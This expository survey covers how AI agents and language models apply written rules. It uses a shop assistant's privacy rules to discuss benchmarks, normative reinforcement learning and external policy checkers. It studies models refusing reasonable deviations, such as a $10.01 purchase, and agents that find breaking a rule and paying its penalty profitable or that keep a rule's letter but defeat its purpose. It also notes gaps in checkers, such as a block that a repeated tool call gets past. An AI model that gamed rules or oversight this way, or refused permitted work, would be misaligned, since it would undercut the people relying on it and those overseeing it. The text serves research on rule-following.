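R1 applies to personal data, but the shop's database contains entries such as "kettle, 3 May". To apply R1 to such an entry, the assistant has to recognise it as order history, which R6 classes as personal data. R6 doesn't settle what counts as order history. Before telling a stranger "she rang us about a kettle", the assistant still has to decide whether that reveals order history. A constitutive rule like R6 therefore moves the open texture to another term, ideally one that is easier to apply.

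R6 is also only a partial definition, because it adds order history to personal data without listing what else counts. A model could wrongly ignore R6 because a list of ordered kettles may not seem personal. It could also treat R6 as the complete definition and conclude that an address is not personal data. If the shop wants a complete definition, it should write "personal data means" and give the full list.

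Political scientists use models to sort texts into categories defined in a codebook, so they have developed tests for the first mistake. *Codebook LLMs* (2024) replaces the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1, or swaps them so that each name has another category's definition. A model that follows the definitions should still choose the label whose definition fits the text. Another test adds a note that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and adds a sentence about elephants to the document. The model has to answer correctly with and without each addition. Two small models, Mistral-7B and Llama-8B, did poorly on this test.

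Results from tests that swap names can be hard to interpret, though. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), the instructions and some definitions still used the original names after the swap, so a model might fail because the prompt was inconsistent. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) counts how often answers match the supplied definition and how often they match the original name, but cautions that a match doesn't reveal which information the model used.

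As a simpler check, the shop could replace "personal data" with "Class 4 records" throughout its rules and define the new term in full. If the assistant protected order history under the new name but not the old one, the everyday meaning of "personal data" would be the likely cause. *SafePyramid*'s invented frameworks also require models to learn new terms, but those terms have no everyday meaning that could conflict with their definitions.

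### Text and purpose

When a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, legal textualists follow the wording and purposivists follow the purpose. Suppose R7 exists so that the shop can later check what happened on a call. An assistant that pauses the recording while a caller reads out a card number violates the wording but does little harm to the purpose. If it instead mutes the microphone and leaves the recording running, it complies with the wording but defeats the purpose.

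The best argument for following a rule's text is that everyone can read it, so staff and customers can predict what the assistant will do and a manager can check whether it did so. A rule's purpose is harder to establish. R1 might exist to protect customers or to protect the shop from fines, and those aims could lead to different actions. A persuasive caller can also argue that R1 was never meant for someone in their position. If the text produces a bad result, the shop can amend it, which is safer than letting the rule change from one conversation to the next.

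The best argument for interpreting rules by their purpose is that people write them with ordinary situations in mind. A restaurant's ban on dogs, read literally, excludes a blind customer's guide dog, which the owner probably didn't intend. Lon Fuller, who debated the park rule with Hart, asked whether it would ban a working military truck mounted on a pedestal as a war memorial. He used the case to argue that readers rely on a rule's purpose even when its words seem clear. Considering purpose also helps to deal with evasion. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses the term "norm avoidance" for following the letter of a norm but not its spirit, and argues that agents trained under formally defined norms are prone to it.

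It seems sensible for a shop's assistant to use a rule's purpose to add restrictions more readily than to remove them, at least for acts that nobody can undo. If the assistant needlessly refuses to confirm an address, the caller loses a few minutes, but it can't take back an address it disclosed by mistake.

### People and models on the same cases

*Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) tested this disagreement with four rules, including "no vehicles in the park" and the restaurant's ban on dogs. Each rule had four kinds of case. For the restaurant, an unruly dog violates both the text and the purpose, a guide dog violates only the text, a naughty pet monkey violates only the purpose, and a business dinner violates neither. In the first experiment, 115 people and four models rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in each case broke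 the rule.

Both a rule's text and its purpose affected how people and every model answered. For people, violating the text raised the rating by about three points. The researchers also wrote new cases that the models could not have seen in training. People unexpectedly gave slightly less weight to the text in these cases. All four models did too, which is good evidence against simple memorisation.

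In a later experiment with four newer, smaller models, the median correlation with people's average ratings was about 0.91. This somewhat overstates how well the models match people, because a rule's text and purpose agree in half the cases. Models can differ considerably when the two conflict. In another experiment, which prompted models to reflect before answering, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 98% of cases that broke only the text and 24% of those that broke only the purpose. Gemini 1.5 Pro's figures were 70% and 49%. A 2026 revision of the study added models such as GPT-5.5 and found that more reasoning effort usually made no detectable difference.

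DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, asked 303 people and 13 models what they would do in various scenarios. In one, a friend has asked for flour costing no more than $10, and the shop charges $10.01. There, 92.3% of the people would buy it, while the models mostly refused. People's answers also depended on how far a limit was exceeded. Most (59.6%) would approve a delivery 0.01 miles outside the permitted radius, but 90.6% would refuse one 15 miles outside it.

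These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Nunes and colleagues, because judging whether an action breaks a rule is different from deciding whether to take it. Someone can accept that paying $10.01 breaks the instruction and still buy the flour. A model could therefore match people well when judging violations but be much stricter than they are when acting.

Strictness isn't always a fault. In another scenario, 79.1% of people would approve welfare benefits for a family earning one dollar over the limit, but an official who did so might be breaking the law. DiSorbo and colleagues acknowledge that professionals may follow policy more closely than the public does. The yes-or-no format also excluded the sensible option of phoning the friend. *GAIN* (2026), which tests conflicts between norms and business goals, lets the model comply, deviate or escalate.

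Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 50 people's explanations reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's from 42.6 to 15.9 percentage points. The effect partly carried over to scenarios outside the training data. A shop might want this effect for refunds but not for R1.

### Real policies with several readings

In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) looked for ambiguities in Amazon's published return policy, such as what counts as "unused condition". They wrote 40 return requests that depend on these ambiguities and paired each with ten simulated customers, giving 400 scenarios. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B acted as the service agent. Each scenario could end in one of seven outcomes, including a full refund, a refusal and escalation to a person.

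All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of scenarios, and all four differed in 13.3%. Some of this disagreement comes from individual models giving inconsistent answers. In three runs of each model on a sample of scenarios, two runs of GPT-4.1 agreed 69.5% of the time, and two runs of gpt-oss-120b agreed only 28.6% of the time. If a model chose at random among three or four equally likely outcomes, two runs would agree about as often as they did for gpt-oss-120b, and four runs would all agree only 2% to 4% of the time. The 4.2% figure alone is therefore not enough to conclude that each model has its own settled reading of the policy.

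Two human annotators also had trouble, disagreeing substantially when they marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the tasks without seeing any model's answer. The benchmark therefore uses a judge model to rate whether the agent justified its decision from the policy, rather than checking for a single correct outcome. Giving agents a definite rule for each ambiguity raised policy adherence by 0.26 on a five-point scale. That is a modest gain, though the judge's scores are rough. Human annotators using the same kind of scale gave identical ratings only 23% of the time.

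Outcomes also varied with personality. Simulated customers who were more neurotic or extraverted did slightly better, and agents with a "very helpful" persona refused less often than "direct" ones. These effects were small, but a retailer would have difficulty justifying them to a customer who was refused a refund.

### Facts the model can't see

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) introduces PhantomPolicy, a benchmark for studying missing facts. In one case, a user asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and management may see. Neither the file's name nor the folder listing reveals this.

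The benchmark has 60 risky cases like this one and 60 safe ones. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, committed violations in 90% to 98% of the risky cases. But the models had neither the company's rules nor the relevant facts, and their instructions included "don't ask unnecessary questions, just get things done", so the result is weak evidence of how well they can follow rules.

Adding general company rules to the prompt, but still no facts about particular files and people, cut the violation rate from 95.3% to 40.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate fell to 25%, while GPT-5.4 nano's stayed at 85%. The models presumably improved by being more cautious. The study counts violations in the safe cases but not needless refusals, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

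Wu and Gong also built a checker called Sentinel, which has access to the hidden facts. It stores people, documents and projects in a graph and checks each action in four steps:

1. It translates the action into proposed changes to the graph, such as "data flows from this report to Tom".
2. It makes those changes in a temporary copy.
3. It checks the copy against seven conditions, for example that every recipient is still active.
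4. It allows the action if all the conditions hold and blocks it if a strict condition fails. If a softer condition fails or a fact is missing, it asks for clarification.

Suppose an agent reads a document meant for partners, then a confidential financial report, and then tries to email a summary of both to Tom, who works for another company. Reading the files is harmless, so Sentinel allows it but records which files the agent read. When the agent tries to send the email, Sentinel links both files to Tom and blocks the message because of the financial report.

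Sentinel was 93.0% accurate, compared with 68.8% for a filter that checked only visible content. Sentinel missed 37 of the 304 violations and raised five false alarms. The same researchers supplied the facts, the cases and the conditions, so these results show what is possible with complete information. In a separate simulation that started from perfect detection, randomly removing half the people and documents cut detection to 52% on average.

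For R3, Sentinel's third option improves on the Prolog program, which treats an unrecorded fraud hold as no hold. The assistant could ask whether there is a hold before reading out the orders. It would have to ask the fraud team, because the customer may not know about the hold and has an interest in the answer.

### Defaults and escalation

A default applies when no rule covers a case. If the default allows whatever the rules don't forbid, the assistant may delete the recording, which could be the only evidence of an improper disclosure. A default that forbids whatever the rules don't permit would protect the recording but also block harmless acts, as with the question about couriers. A better default might allow acts that the shop can reverse and require approval for the rest.

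Whether the rules have a gap can depend on how one reads them. Read literally, R7's duty to record ends with the session, which leaves open whether the recording may be deleted afterward. Someone who reads rules in light of their purpose could reply that R7 already forbids this, because a duty to record is pointless if anyone may delete the recording a minute later.

No such reading resolves the regulator's request, and neither did sceptical or credulous reasoning, so the assistant should escalate it. It should escalate selectively, however. In *Policy-as-Skill*, Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026) added a fixed program that could override a model's decisions on 600 policy tasks. Accuracy on the 150 conflict tasks rose from 40.7% to 100%, but the correct answer to all of them was "needs review". A program that sent every case to a person would have scored the same on those tasks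 and left staff to do all the work. Accuracy on risk classification fell from 70.7% to 47.3%.

### When the answer key chooses one reading

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, for places where the policy supports more than one action but the scoring accepts only one. Three models attempted each of 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks four times. Cao found 15 loopholes in the airline policy and two in the retail policy. The airline loopholes affected seven tasks, but the retail loopholes affected none because the retail software blocks the disputed actions.

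Agents succeeded in 37% of runs on the affected airline tasks and 51% on the others. Cao attributes the difference to ambiguity, but two tasks account for nearly all of it.

| Airline tasks | GPT-5 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | Mistral-Large-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compensation tasks | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| Other five affected tasks | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| 43 unaffected tasks | 64.5% | 48.3% | 40.7% |

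Both compensation tasks concern delayed flights. The policy lets an agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The answer key requires a certificate without any change or cancellation, but the agents usually withheld it. The agents' reading seems more natural. Cao distinguishes loopholes, where the key follows one defensible reading, from annotation conflicts, where no reading supports the key. These two tasks are close to annotation conflicts.

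On the other five affected tasks, the three models together succeeded in 50% of runs, about the same rate as on the unaffected tasks. Only GPT-5 did worse, and with 20 runs per model, that could easily be due to which tasks happened to be affected. Ambiguity can make a score meaningless even without lowering it, because an agent may get full marks for guessing the annotator's preference.

Two of the five show how this happens. The airline forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets passengers upgrade their cabin, and its policy doesn't specify whether a passenger may upgrade first and then change the flight. A later revision, τ³-bench, allows this in one task and refuses it in another. One added sentence in the policy would settle this, but the revision leaves the policy unchanged, so the next person to write a task will face the same question.

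### Which failures belong to the model

A low score is evidence of poor rule-following only if the rules settle the case, the model could have found the relevant facts, and the answer key matches the rules. In the compensation tasks, the answer key doesn't match the rules, and in the upgrade tasks, the rules don't settle the case. Disagreement between models in *DRIP-R* is mostly due to flaws in the return policy. When the prompt in PhantomPolicy doesn't include the rules, the violations are due to flaws in the system around the model. The flour scenario tests whether a model shares the public's view of when to depart from an instruction, which is a different skill from following the instruction.

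Some failures are the model's fault even when the rules are poor. If two customers make identical requests and the assistant refunds only one, the shop has treated them unequally, although either answer might be defensible alone. If the assistant has a tool for checking fraud holds and doesn't use it, it is responsible for not knowing whether there is a hold. And if it reads a customer's orders to a stranger because a list of kettles doesn't sound personal, it has broken R1, since R6 settles that case.

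## Agents built to reason about norms

A designer who wants agents to follow a rule can make violations impossible, which is called regimentation, or allow them and respond when they occur, which is called enforcement. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues (2013), in *Regulated MAS*, credit the distinction to Jones and Sergot and illustrate it with a bank. The bank's software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, treat the choice as part of the wider problem of getting agents to comply with the norms a designer has specified.

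The shop could regiment R1 by having its database withhold a customer's address until the caller passes the identity check. If this lock were perfect, nobody could break R1, and deleting R4 and R5 would change nothing. A formal model of the system would contain no state in which an improper disclosure had happened, so "if there is one, notify the privacy officer" would be trivially true. Under perfect regimentation, contrary-to-duty obligations therefore never apply. Noriega and colleagues add that a constraint nobody can break resembles a law of physics more than a norm.

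In practice, locking the database doesn't prevent every disclosure. The assistant might find the address in the notes of an earlier call, and the database can't control what the assistant then tells a stranger. Regimentation also suits prohibitions better than duties, because blocking actions doesn't make an agent perform a required one, such as sending an email. A sensible shop would lock the database and keep R4 for disclosures the lock can't prevent.

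### Weighing obligations against desires

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, in *The BOID Architecture*, designed an agent that can break its obligations. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each of these four components is a set of conditional rules, and the agent combines their conclusions into goals. Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, give the procedure:

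1. Start with a set containing the agent's observations, which no rule can override.
2. Find the rules whose conditions hold and whose conclusions are neither in the set already nor contradicted by it.
3. Apply the one with the highest priority and add its conclusion. If several rules tie, continue with a separate set for each.
4. Repeat until no rule applies.

The order of the components defines the agent's type. Of the 24 possible orders, Dastani and van der Torre consider only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent that ranked its desires above its beliefs would engage in wishful thinking. A social agent puts obligations before desires, a selfish agent puts desires before obligations, and a stable agent puts intentions before desires.

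Suppose a stranger asks the shop's assistant for a customer's address. The assistant has a desire to give callers what they ask for, an obligation not to disclose the address (R1), and an obligation to notify the privacy officer if it does (R4). If the assistant is social, R1 applies first and adds "don't disclose", which blocks the desire. If it is selfish, the desire applies first and adds "disclose", which blocks R1 and meets the condition of R4, so the procedure also adds "notify".

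The selfish assistant therefore plans to break R1 and report itself. Its final set contains the correct duty that applies after the breach but nothing from R1, because the procedure skips any rule whose conclusion the set contradicts. A judge would have to go back to the rules to find the violation.

Intentions can conflict with obligations. In Dastani and van der Torre's example, someone intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit their mother, and goes to the cinema unless they reconsider. If the shop's assistant ranked intentions above obligations, it would keep reading out a verified customer's orders even if a fraud hold appeared halfway through.

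Ranking whole components against each other is probably too coarse for most rule sets. The shop may want R1 to outrank every desire, but still let the assistant weigh a mild preference for replacements over refunds against the customer's wishes. Dastani and van der Torre let designers split components into smaller ones, but someone then has to rank the individual rules.

### A theorem prover beside a learning agent

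Later work adds norms to agents that learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards for its actions and learns a policy, which selects an action in each state to maximise the expected total reward. Later rewards usually count for less.

Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) wanted such agents to cope with changing values and with situations where compliance is impossible. Their normative supervisor is a separate program that checks the agent's options before each move:

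1. It translates the current state into facts, using labels such as "the ghost is next to Pac-Man".
2. It combines these facts with the norms, written in defeasible deontic logic, and with the constraint that the agent can take only one action at a time.
3. The theorem prover SPINdle derives which actions are forbidden.
4. The supervisor removes those actions, and the agent takes the best of the rest.
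5. If no action is left, the supervisor scores each one by how much of the rule set it violates and allows only the least bad.

The supervisor regiments the norms as long as a compliant action exists. Unlike a simple lock, it also gives guidance when there isn't one.

In 2022, Neufeld tested the supervisor on a small version of Pac-Man with a five-by-three grid and one ghost. Pac-Man earns 500 points for eating all the food. Eating a power pellet turns the ghost blue, and Pac-Man can then eat it for another 200 points. The norms require Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under two constitutive rules, eating a person is not benevolent, and eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. As with R1 and R6, no single norm explicitly forbids eating the blue ghost.

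A filter can act too late. In Neufeld's example, the supervisor flags a private road as forbidden only when a self-driving car reaches it, so the car has to turn back, although it could have planned a legal route from the start. Neufeld therefore also used the prover during training. Whenever the prover derived that an action was forbidden, the agent received a penalty, which was recorded separately from the game score.

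The table shows the results of 1,000 test games after 9,000 training games.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 442 | 851 |
| Supervisor filters moves | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Penalties during training | 82.0% | 434 | 142 |
| Penalties and filter | 86.3% | 448 | 1 |

The filter eliminated the violations, but the agent played badly because the filter blocked the strategy it had learned. Penalties let it learn a different strategy but left 142 violations. Adding the filter as well reduced these to one, so most had been avoidable and training had not found the most compliant policy available. The remaining violation was an accident in which Pac-Man ran into a ghost just as he ate the power pellet.

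Exceptions worked as intended. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, the prover stopped deriving the prohibition, and the agents trained with penalties scored exactly the same as the agent with no norms.

### Why the prover's penalties miss contrary-to-duty obligations

Neufeld identifies a failure that involves three possible actions. Suppose the shop's assistant can keep quiet, read out an address without the card number, or read out both. R1 requires it to keep quiet, but under another rule, if it does disclose data to a stranger, it must leave out the card number.

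Because the agent can take only one action, the duty to keep quiet forbids both disclosures. The one-action constraints are strict rules, so they override the defeasible rule about leaving out the number. Both disclosures receive the same penalty, so the agent has no reason to choose the less harmful one.

*Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) handles this by counting violations. Reading out only the address then counts as one violation and reading out both counts as two, so the penalties differ. The paper also replaces the prover with a precomputed filter, which makes training much faster because the prover no longer has to run at every step.

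Even with this improvement, checking one state and one action doesn't fit R4 well. Whether a notice is late depends on when the disclosure happened, so the agent needs some record of the past.

### Restraining bolts

Restraining bolts provide that record. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) named them after the devices that keep droids obedient in *Star Wars*. A designer writes a requirement in temporal logic, and a program converts it into an automaton, a small machine that reads the trace one step at a time. The agent also observes the automaton's current state, so it can tell, for example, whether it has already verified the caller. It earns extra reward when the trace satisfies the formula.

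Rewarding compliance can backfire if a norm is conditional. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows this with a merchant that crosses a map, gathers wood and ore, and sells them at a market. One norm forbids cutting wood. The merchant complies at every step where it isn't cutting a tree, so it earns the reward r just by staying in the game.

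They compare three policies on a small map. The merchant can sell only ore, sell both ore and wood, or stay in an area with bandits and keep trying hopelessly to escape. A resource is worth 50 points when gathered and 100 when sold, and each step's rewards count for 90% as much as those of the step before. The merchant gives up the wood only if r is more than 103.1, but it goes to market instead of staying with the bandits only if r is less than 60.0, so no value of r meets both conditions.

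Neufeld and colleagues therefore penalise violations instead. If α is obligatory when β holds, the violation formula is

◇(β ∧ ¬α)

which means that at some point β is true and α is not. An agent that waits around earns nothing. After a violation, the automaton resets so that it can detect the next one. A permission that makes an exception becomes a reward that cancels the penalty.

To test contrary-to-duty obligations, they gave the merchant two norms. It must stay out of dangerous areas, with a penalty of 5. If bandits attack it in one, it must give up its goods instead of fighting, with a penalty of 120. The only way to market led through a dangerous area, where the merchant gave up its goods as required. It then avoided a second dangerous area, although going through it would have led to more resources. Without the reset, it would have entered the second area, because after the first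 violation it would have been penalised either way.

The merchant also handled an exception and a deadline. When the norms permitted it to cut wood only if it had none, it cut wood once. When they required it to reach the market before sunset, it took a shorter, less profitable route. These are individual demonstrations on a small map after 5,000 training games, so they don't show how often violations would occur in a less predictable setting.

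### When a breach is worth its price

The merchant's penalty for entering a dangerous area is only 5, but it was enough to keep the merchant out of the second area. This is presumably because the repair there involves losing whatever the merchant is carrying, whereas the repair at the shop is just an email.

Suppose an agent at the shop earns 10 points for satisfying a caller and loses 6 for each rule it breaks and 1 for the effort of sending a notice. A stranger asks for an address.

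| Policy | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep quiet | 0 | 0 |
| Disclose, then notify | 10 − 6 − 1 | 3 |
| Disclose and don't notify | 10 − 6 − 6 | −2 |

The best policy is to disclose the address and notify the privacy officer. Nothing has gone wrong in the learning, because this is what the numbers reward. More generally, if a breach gains g, the repair costs c and each violation costs p, breaking the rule and repairing it is the best policy whenever

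c < p < g − c

In this example that means any penalty between 1 and 9. Below 1, the agent discloses without giving the notice, and above 9 it does not disclose.

A higher penalty for R1 would solve the problem for this caller, but the problem would return if a caller's satisfaction were worth 50 points, or if a monitor caught only some of the disclosures and so lowered the expected penalty. The result is even worse if the designer penalises only uncompensated violations, following the definition of a compliant trace used in business process checking. If the notice counts as full compensation, disclosing and notifying then earns 9 points.

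For some rules, it is acceptable to break the rule and accept the penalty. A supplier may reasonably deliver late and pay the agreed fee, and the customer may be content with that. R1 isn't meant to work this way, and the stranger's victim receives none of the points.

### Ranking the norms

Ranking norms can prevent an agent from violating a higher norm to satisfy a lower one or earn more reward. *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2025) treats each norm as a separate objective and has the designer rank them. The agent should first minimise violations of the highest norm, then of the next, and consider its own rewards last. An algorithm calculates the smallest penalties that produce this behaviour.

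When the merchant's only norm was to avoid danger, it circled near its home until time ran out. In another test, it also had a higher-priority norm to reach the market before sunset. It then went through the one dangerous area it couldn't avoid and stayed out of the other.

The algorithm set the penalties at 15.5 for missing the market and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. The market norm is more important but has the smaller penalty, presumably because a merchant who never reaches the market also loses its income. The size of a penalty therefore doesn't show how important the norm is, and a designer who set penalties by importance could easily get them wrong. For the earlier pair of norms about bandits, the algorithm calculated penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, while the researchers had previously chosen 5 and 120 by trial and error.

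The agent also learns separate values for each norm, so the designer can switch one off later without starting training again. In another test, a permission to cut wood came into force after 15 steps. The merchant passed the first tree, cut the second and then cut no others.

The guarantee has a weakness when applied to rules like R1. It covers the discounted number of violations, so later violations count for less. If each step counts for 90% of the one before, a violation ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. An agent could therefore prefer one or even two violations later to one now. The calculation is also slow. For the two norms about sunset and danger, it took about two and a half hours on a map small enough to draw in a figure.

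A strict ranking can also go wrong when an agent can't eliminate the risk of a violation. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, point out that the agent may then ignore its task and every lower-ranked norm to reduce that risk slightly. Every conversation at the shop carries a small risk of disclosing personal data, so an assistant that put R1 strictly first might refuse to talk to anyone.

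They relax the ranking so that a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a small decline on a higher one, and report better overall performance. They also use neural networks, which can handle a larger Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, and find the penalties by sampling. Relaxing the ranking brings back trade-offs between norms, but the designer now has to state which ones are acceptable.

### Obligations that allow for chance

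In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) avoid adjusting rewards because they think balancing rewards becomes more arbitrary as moral conflicts multiply. In their main example, a drone carries biohazardous material across a windy city to a hospital. It gains 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 everywhere else. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The shortest route takes it near a children's playground, where contamination would be especially harmful.

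No route can guarantee that the wind won't blow the drone off course, so the obligation includes a probability:

⊗[α s-stit: P≥0.75(¬◇playground)]

Here α is the drone, and the formula means that the drone ought to follow a strategy that avoids the playground in at least 75% of possible runs. The obligation covers the whole strategy because a safe move now is of little use if the drone's next move takes it toward the playground.

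In this logic, an agent ought to ensure something if all its optimal strategies ensure it. One algorithm checks whether the agent has a given obligation, and can handle models with tens of thousands of states. If the drone's best route ignores the playground, another algorithm gradually adjusts the policy until it meets the requirement, while keeping the expected reward as high as possible. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) builds on the same logic.

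The designer can interpret the 75% threshold directly, unlike a penalty of 57.5. However, a drone could meet the obligation and still fly over the playground in a quarter of its runs. The formula doesn't require the drone to do anything afterwards, such as report possible contamination, so a contrary-to-duty obligation would need a separate formula.

### PolicyGuide

Language-model agents need a different approach, because a shop that rents a model from another company often can't retrain it. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUIDE*, leave the agent as it is and add an external verifier, which is also a language model. Before deployment, a model converts the policy into a workflow graph, whose nodes are steps such as "identify the customer" and whose edges show what may follow. The researchers check the graph against the policy. Then, each time the user sends a message:

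1. The verifier lists the user's open requests and finds each one's last recorded position in the graph.
2. It moves forward through every step that the conversation satisfies. Facts count only if a tool result confirms them, so a customer's claim to be eligible isn't enough.
3. It stops at the first unmet step and tells the agent what to do next.
4. Ordinary code saves the new position, so the verifier doesn't have to remember it.

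If the agent tries to change data before completing the required steps, the system blocks the call and runs the verifier again. It does this only once per user message, so an agent that immediately repeated the call would succeed.

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecom company. Some tasks require the agent to change the database, and others require it to refuse a request. The telecom tasks also include steps that only the customer can take, such as changing a phone setting. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 completed successfully in all four attempts. PolicyGuard, the same researchers' earlier checker, acts only when the agent tries to change data.

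| Domain | Tasks | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 46.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 59.6% | 60.5% | 61.4% |
| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 20.2% | 61.4% |

The average rose from 42% without a checker to 62% with PolicyGuide, but most of the gain came from telecom, and the retail gain was not statistically significant. The telecom policy contains long sequences of diagnosing a fault, giving an instruction and checking the result, and PolicyGuard does not check anything until the agent tries to make a change.

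The graph and the external verifier were both necessary. On a smaller set of 40 telecom tasks, the agent alone succeeded in all four attempts on 25.0% of tasks. The share was 32.5% with the graph in the agent's own instructions, 35.0% with a verifier that had only the policy text, and 67.5% with the full system. On retail, giving the agent the graph without a verifier lowered its score from 57.5% to 35.0%, so stating the procedure more clearly can hurt performance if nothing outside the agent keeps track of it.

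τ²-bench scores the outcome and not the order of the steps, so Kang and colleagues also audited 160 telecom runs for each system. The agent got the right outcome and followed the whole procedure in 17.5% of runs alone and 56.2% with PolicyGuide. Even among the successful PolicyGuide runs, more than a third broke the required procedure somewhere.

### What a checker outside the agent can and can't supply

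An external checker adds a memory that doesn't depend on the agent's attention, and it can be harder to manipulate. When simulated airline customers made false claims to obtain forbidden changes, they succeeded in 20.0% of attempts against the agent alone and 8.7% with PolicyGuide. The owner can also reuse the checker with another agent. The airline graph that GPT-5.4 wrote, used unchanged, raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48% to 68%.

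A checker can't supply facts that nobody has recorded. Neufeld's supervisor relies on labels that correctly identify a ghost, and Sentinel, the graph-based checker described earlier, relies on complete company records. At the shop, the labels would have to identify which sentences disclose personal data, and deciding that is already much of the difficulty in applying R1.

A checker also doesn't guarantee a correct reading of the rules. PolicyGuide's verifier is the same model as the agent in these tests, so both could misread a rule in the same way. In an audit of 18 failed runs, Kang and colleagues blamed 10 on the verifier handing the customer over to a person too early.

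Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect checker can guarantee that an agent follows a valid procedure only if the checker runs before every action that could be the first to break the procedure. PolicyGuard checks only actions that change data, so it would never check a reply that reads out an address. PolicyGuide would remind the assistant to verify the caller first, but it wouldn't examine the reply before the assistant sent it.

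Most importantly for R4, PolicyGuide's graph describes only compliant conversations. In Kang and colleagues' formal account, once a conversation leaves the graph, nothing that follows can make it valid again. After an improper disclosure, the verifier would therefore have no path to the privacy officer. The shop could add one, but just drawing an arrow from "disclose without verification" to "send notice" would make the breach an approved route. The graph would need to mark the disclosure as a violation and still show what comes next.

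## Training models on rule sets supplied in context

Unlike an external checker, training changes the model itself. It can teach the model to follow one particular rule set without seeing it, or to follow whatever rules appear in the input. If the shop repeals R3, a model that has memorised the rules needs retraining, while one trained to follow rules in its input needs only the new text.

The difference is visible in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Let x be a conversation, y its correct label and r the rule set. A classifier for one fixed policy learns by minimising

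−E[log P(y | x)]

and a model that receives its policy as input learns by minimising

−E[log P(y | r, x)]

Both losses are small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Although the second loss includes r, a model can do well on it while ignoring the rules if every training example has the same r, or if the model can guess y from the conversation alone.

### Rules that a model learns by heart

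Constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, teaches fixed principles. The model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of a written list, then learns from the rewritten answers and from a model's choices between pairs of answers. OpenAI's later method, deliberative alignment, directly teaches reasoning models the company's safety policies so that the models can reason about those policies when they answer. Both methods suit a developer whose rules apply in every conversation, but neither is designed to teach a model to obey a policy it has never seen, such as a shop's.

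Xu (2026), in *A Cost That Practice Accuracy Hides*, tested how well a model can use new rules it has memorized. The rules were two formulas for a fictional battery, one of which makes the usable charge depend on the current. A 2-billion-parameter model answered 128 practice questions with the rule sheet in its prompt. Xu kept the correct answers and trained the model on them without the sheet. In a second version, the model was also given a worked solution while writing its answers.

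Every practice question covered a single period of constant current. Both versions scored 87.5% on new questions of that type with different numbers. Xu also asked questions about two consecutive periods, which require applying the same formula twice. On these, the version trained on answers written from the sheet alone scored 58.3%, while the version that had seen worked solutions scored 23.6%. With a second, independently generated set of training answers, the gap on a comparable test was a smaller 14.6 points. Training the worked-solution version for longer narrowed the gap with both sets, and with the second set the gap was no longer statistically clear.

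Each of these questions reuses only one rule, so the study doesn't test how one rule changes another, as R2 changes R1. Its rules are also formulas rather than norms. Even so, the study gives reason not to judge a model by quizzing it on each rule separately.

Two other results matter more for rule sets that change. The untrained model, with the sheet in its prompt, correctly answered 98.3% of the questions with new numbers, so in this case reading the rules worked better than memorising them. When Xu left the sheet in the prompt during training, the trained model scored 0% on the practised type of question when the sheet was removed. That is a failure if the aim is memorisation, but a rule-following model should depend on the rules it is given.

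Memorising also made the model worse at recognising when information was missing. On 12 questions about a battery layer whose formula the sheet didn't supply, the model correctly declined to give a value in 4 before training and in none afterwards.

### Generating the rules, cases and labels

A model that has to follow any policy needs to train on many of them. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *DynaGuard*, built a guard model and a dataset for this purpose, called DynaBench. They generated the training examples in four steps:

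1. People wrote about 500 rules, then used language models to expand them to 5,000 and removed unclear ones.
2. The researchers combined these rules into 40,000 policies, typically of three or four rules, though the largest had around a hundred. A model reworded them to avoid repetition.
3. A model wrote a conversation for each policy, in which the agent keeps or breaks a rule, sometimes under pressure from the user.
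4. GPT-4o judged the conversation against each rule separately. The label is FAIL if it found any violation and PASS otherwise.

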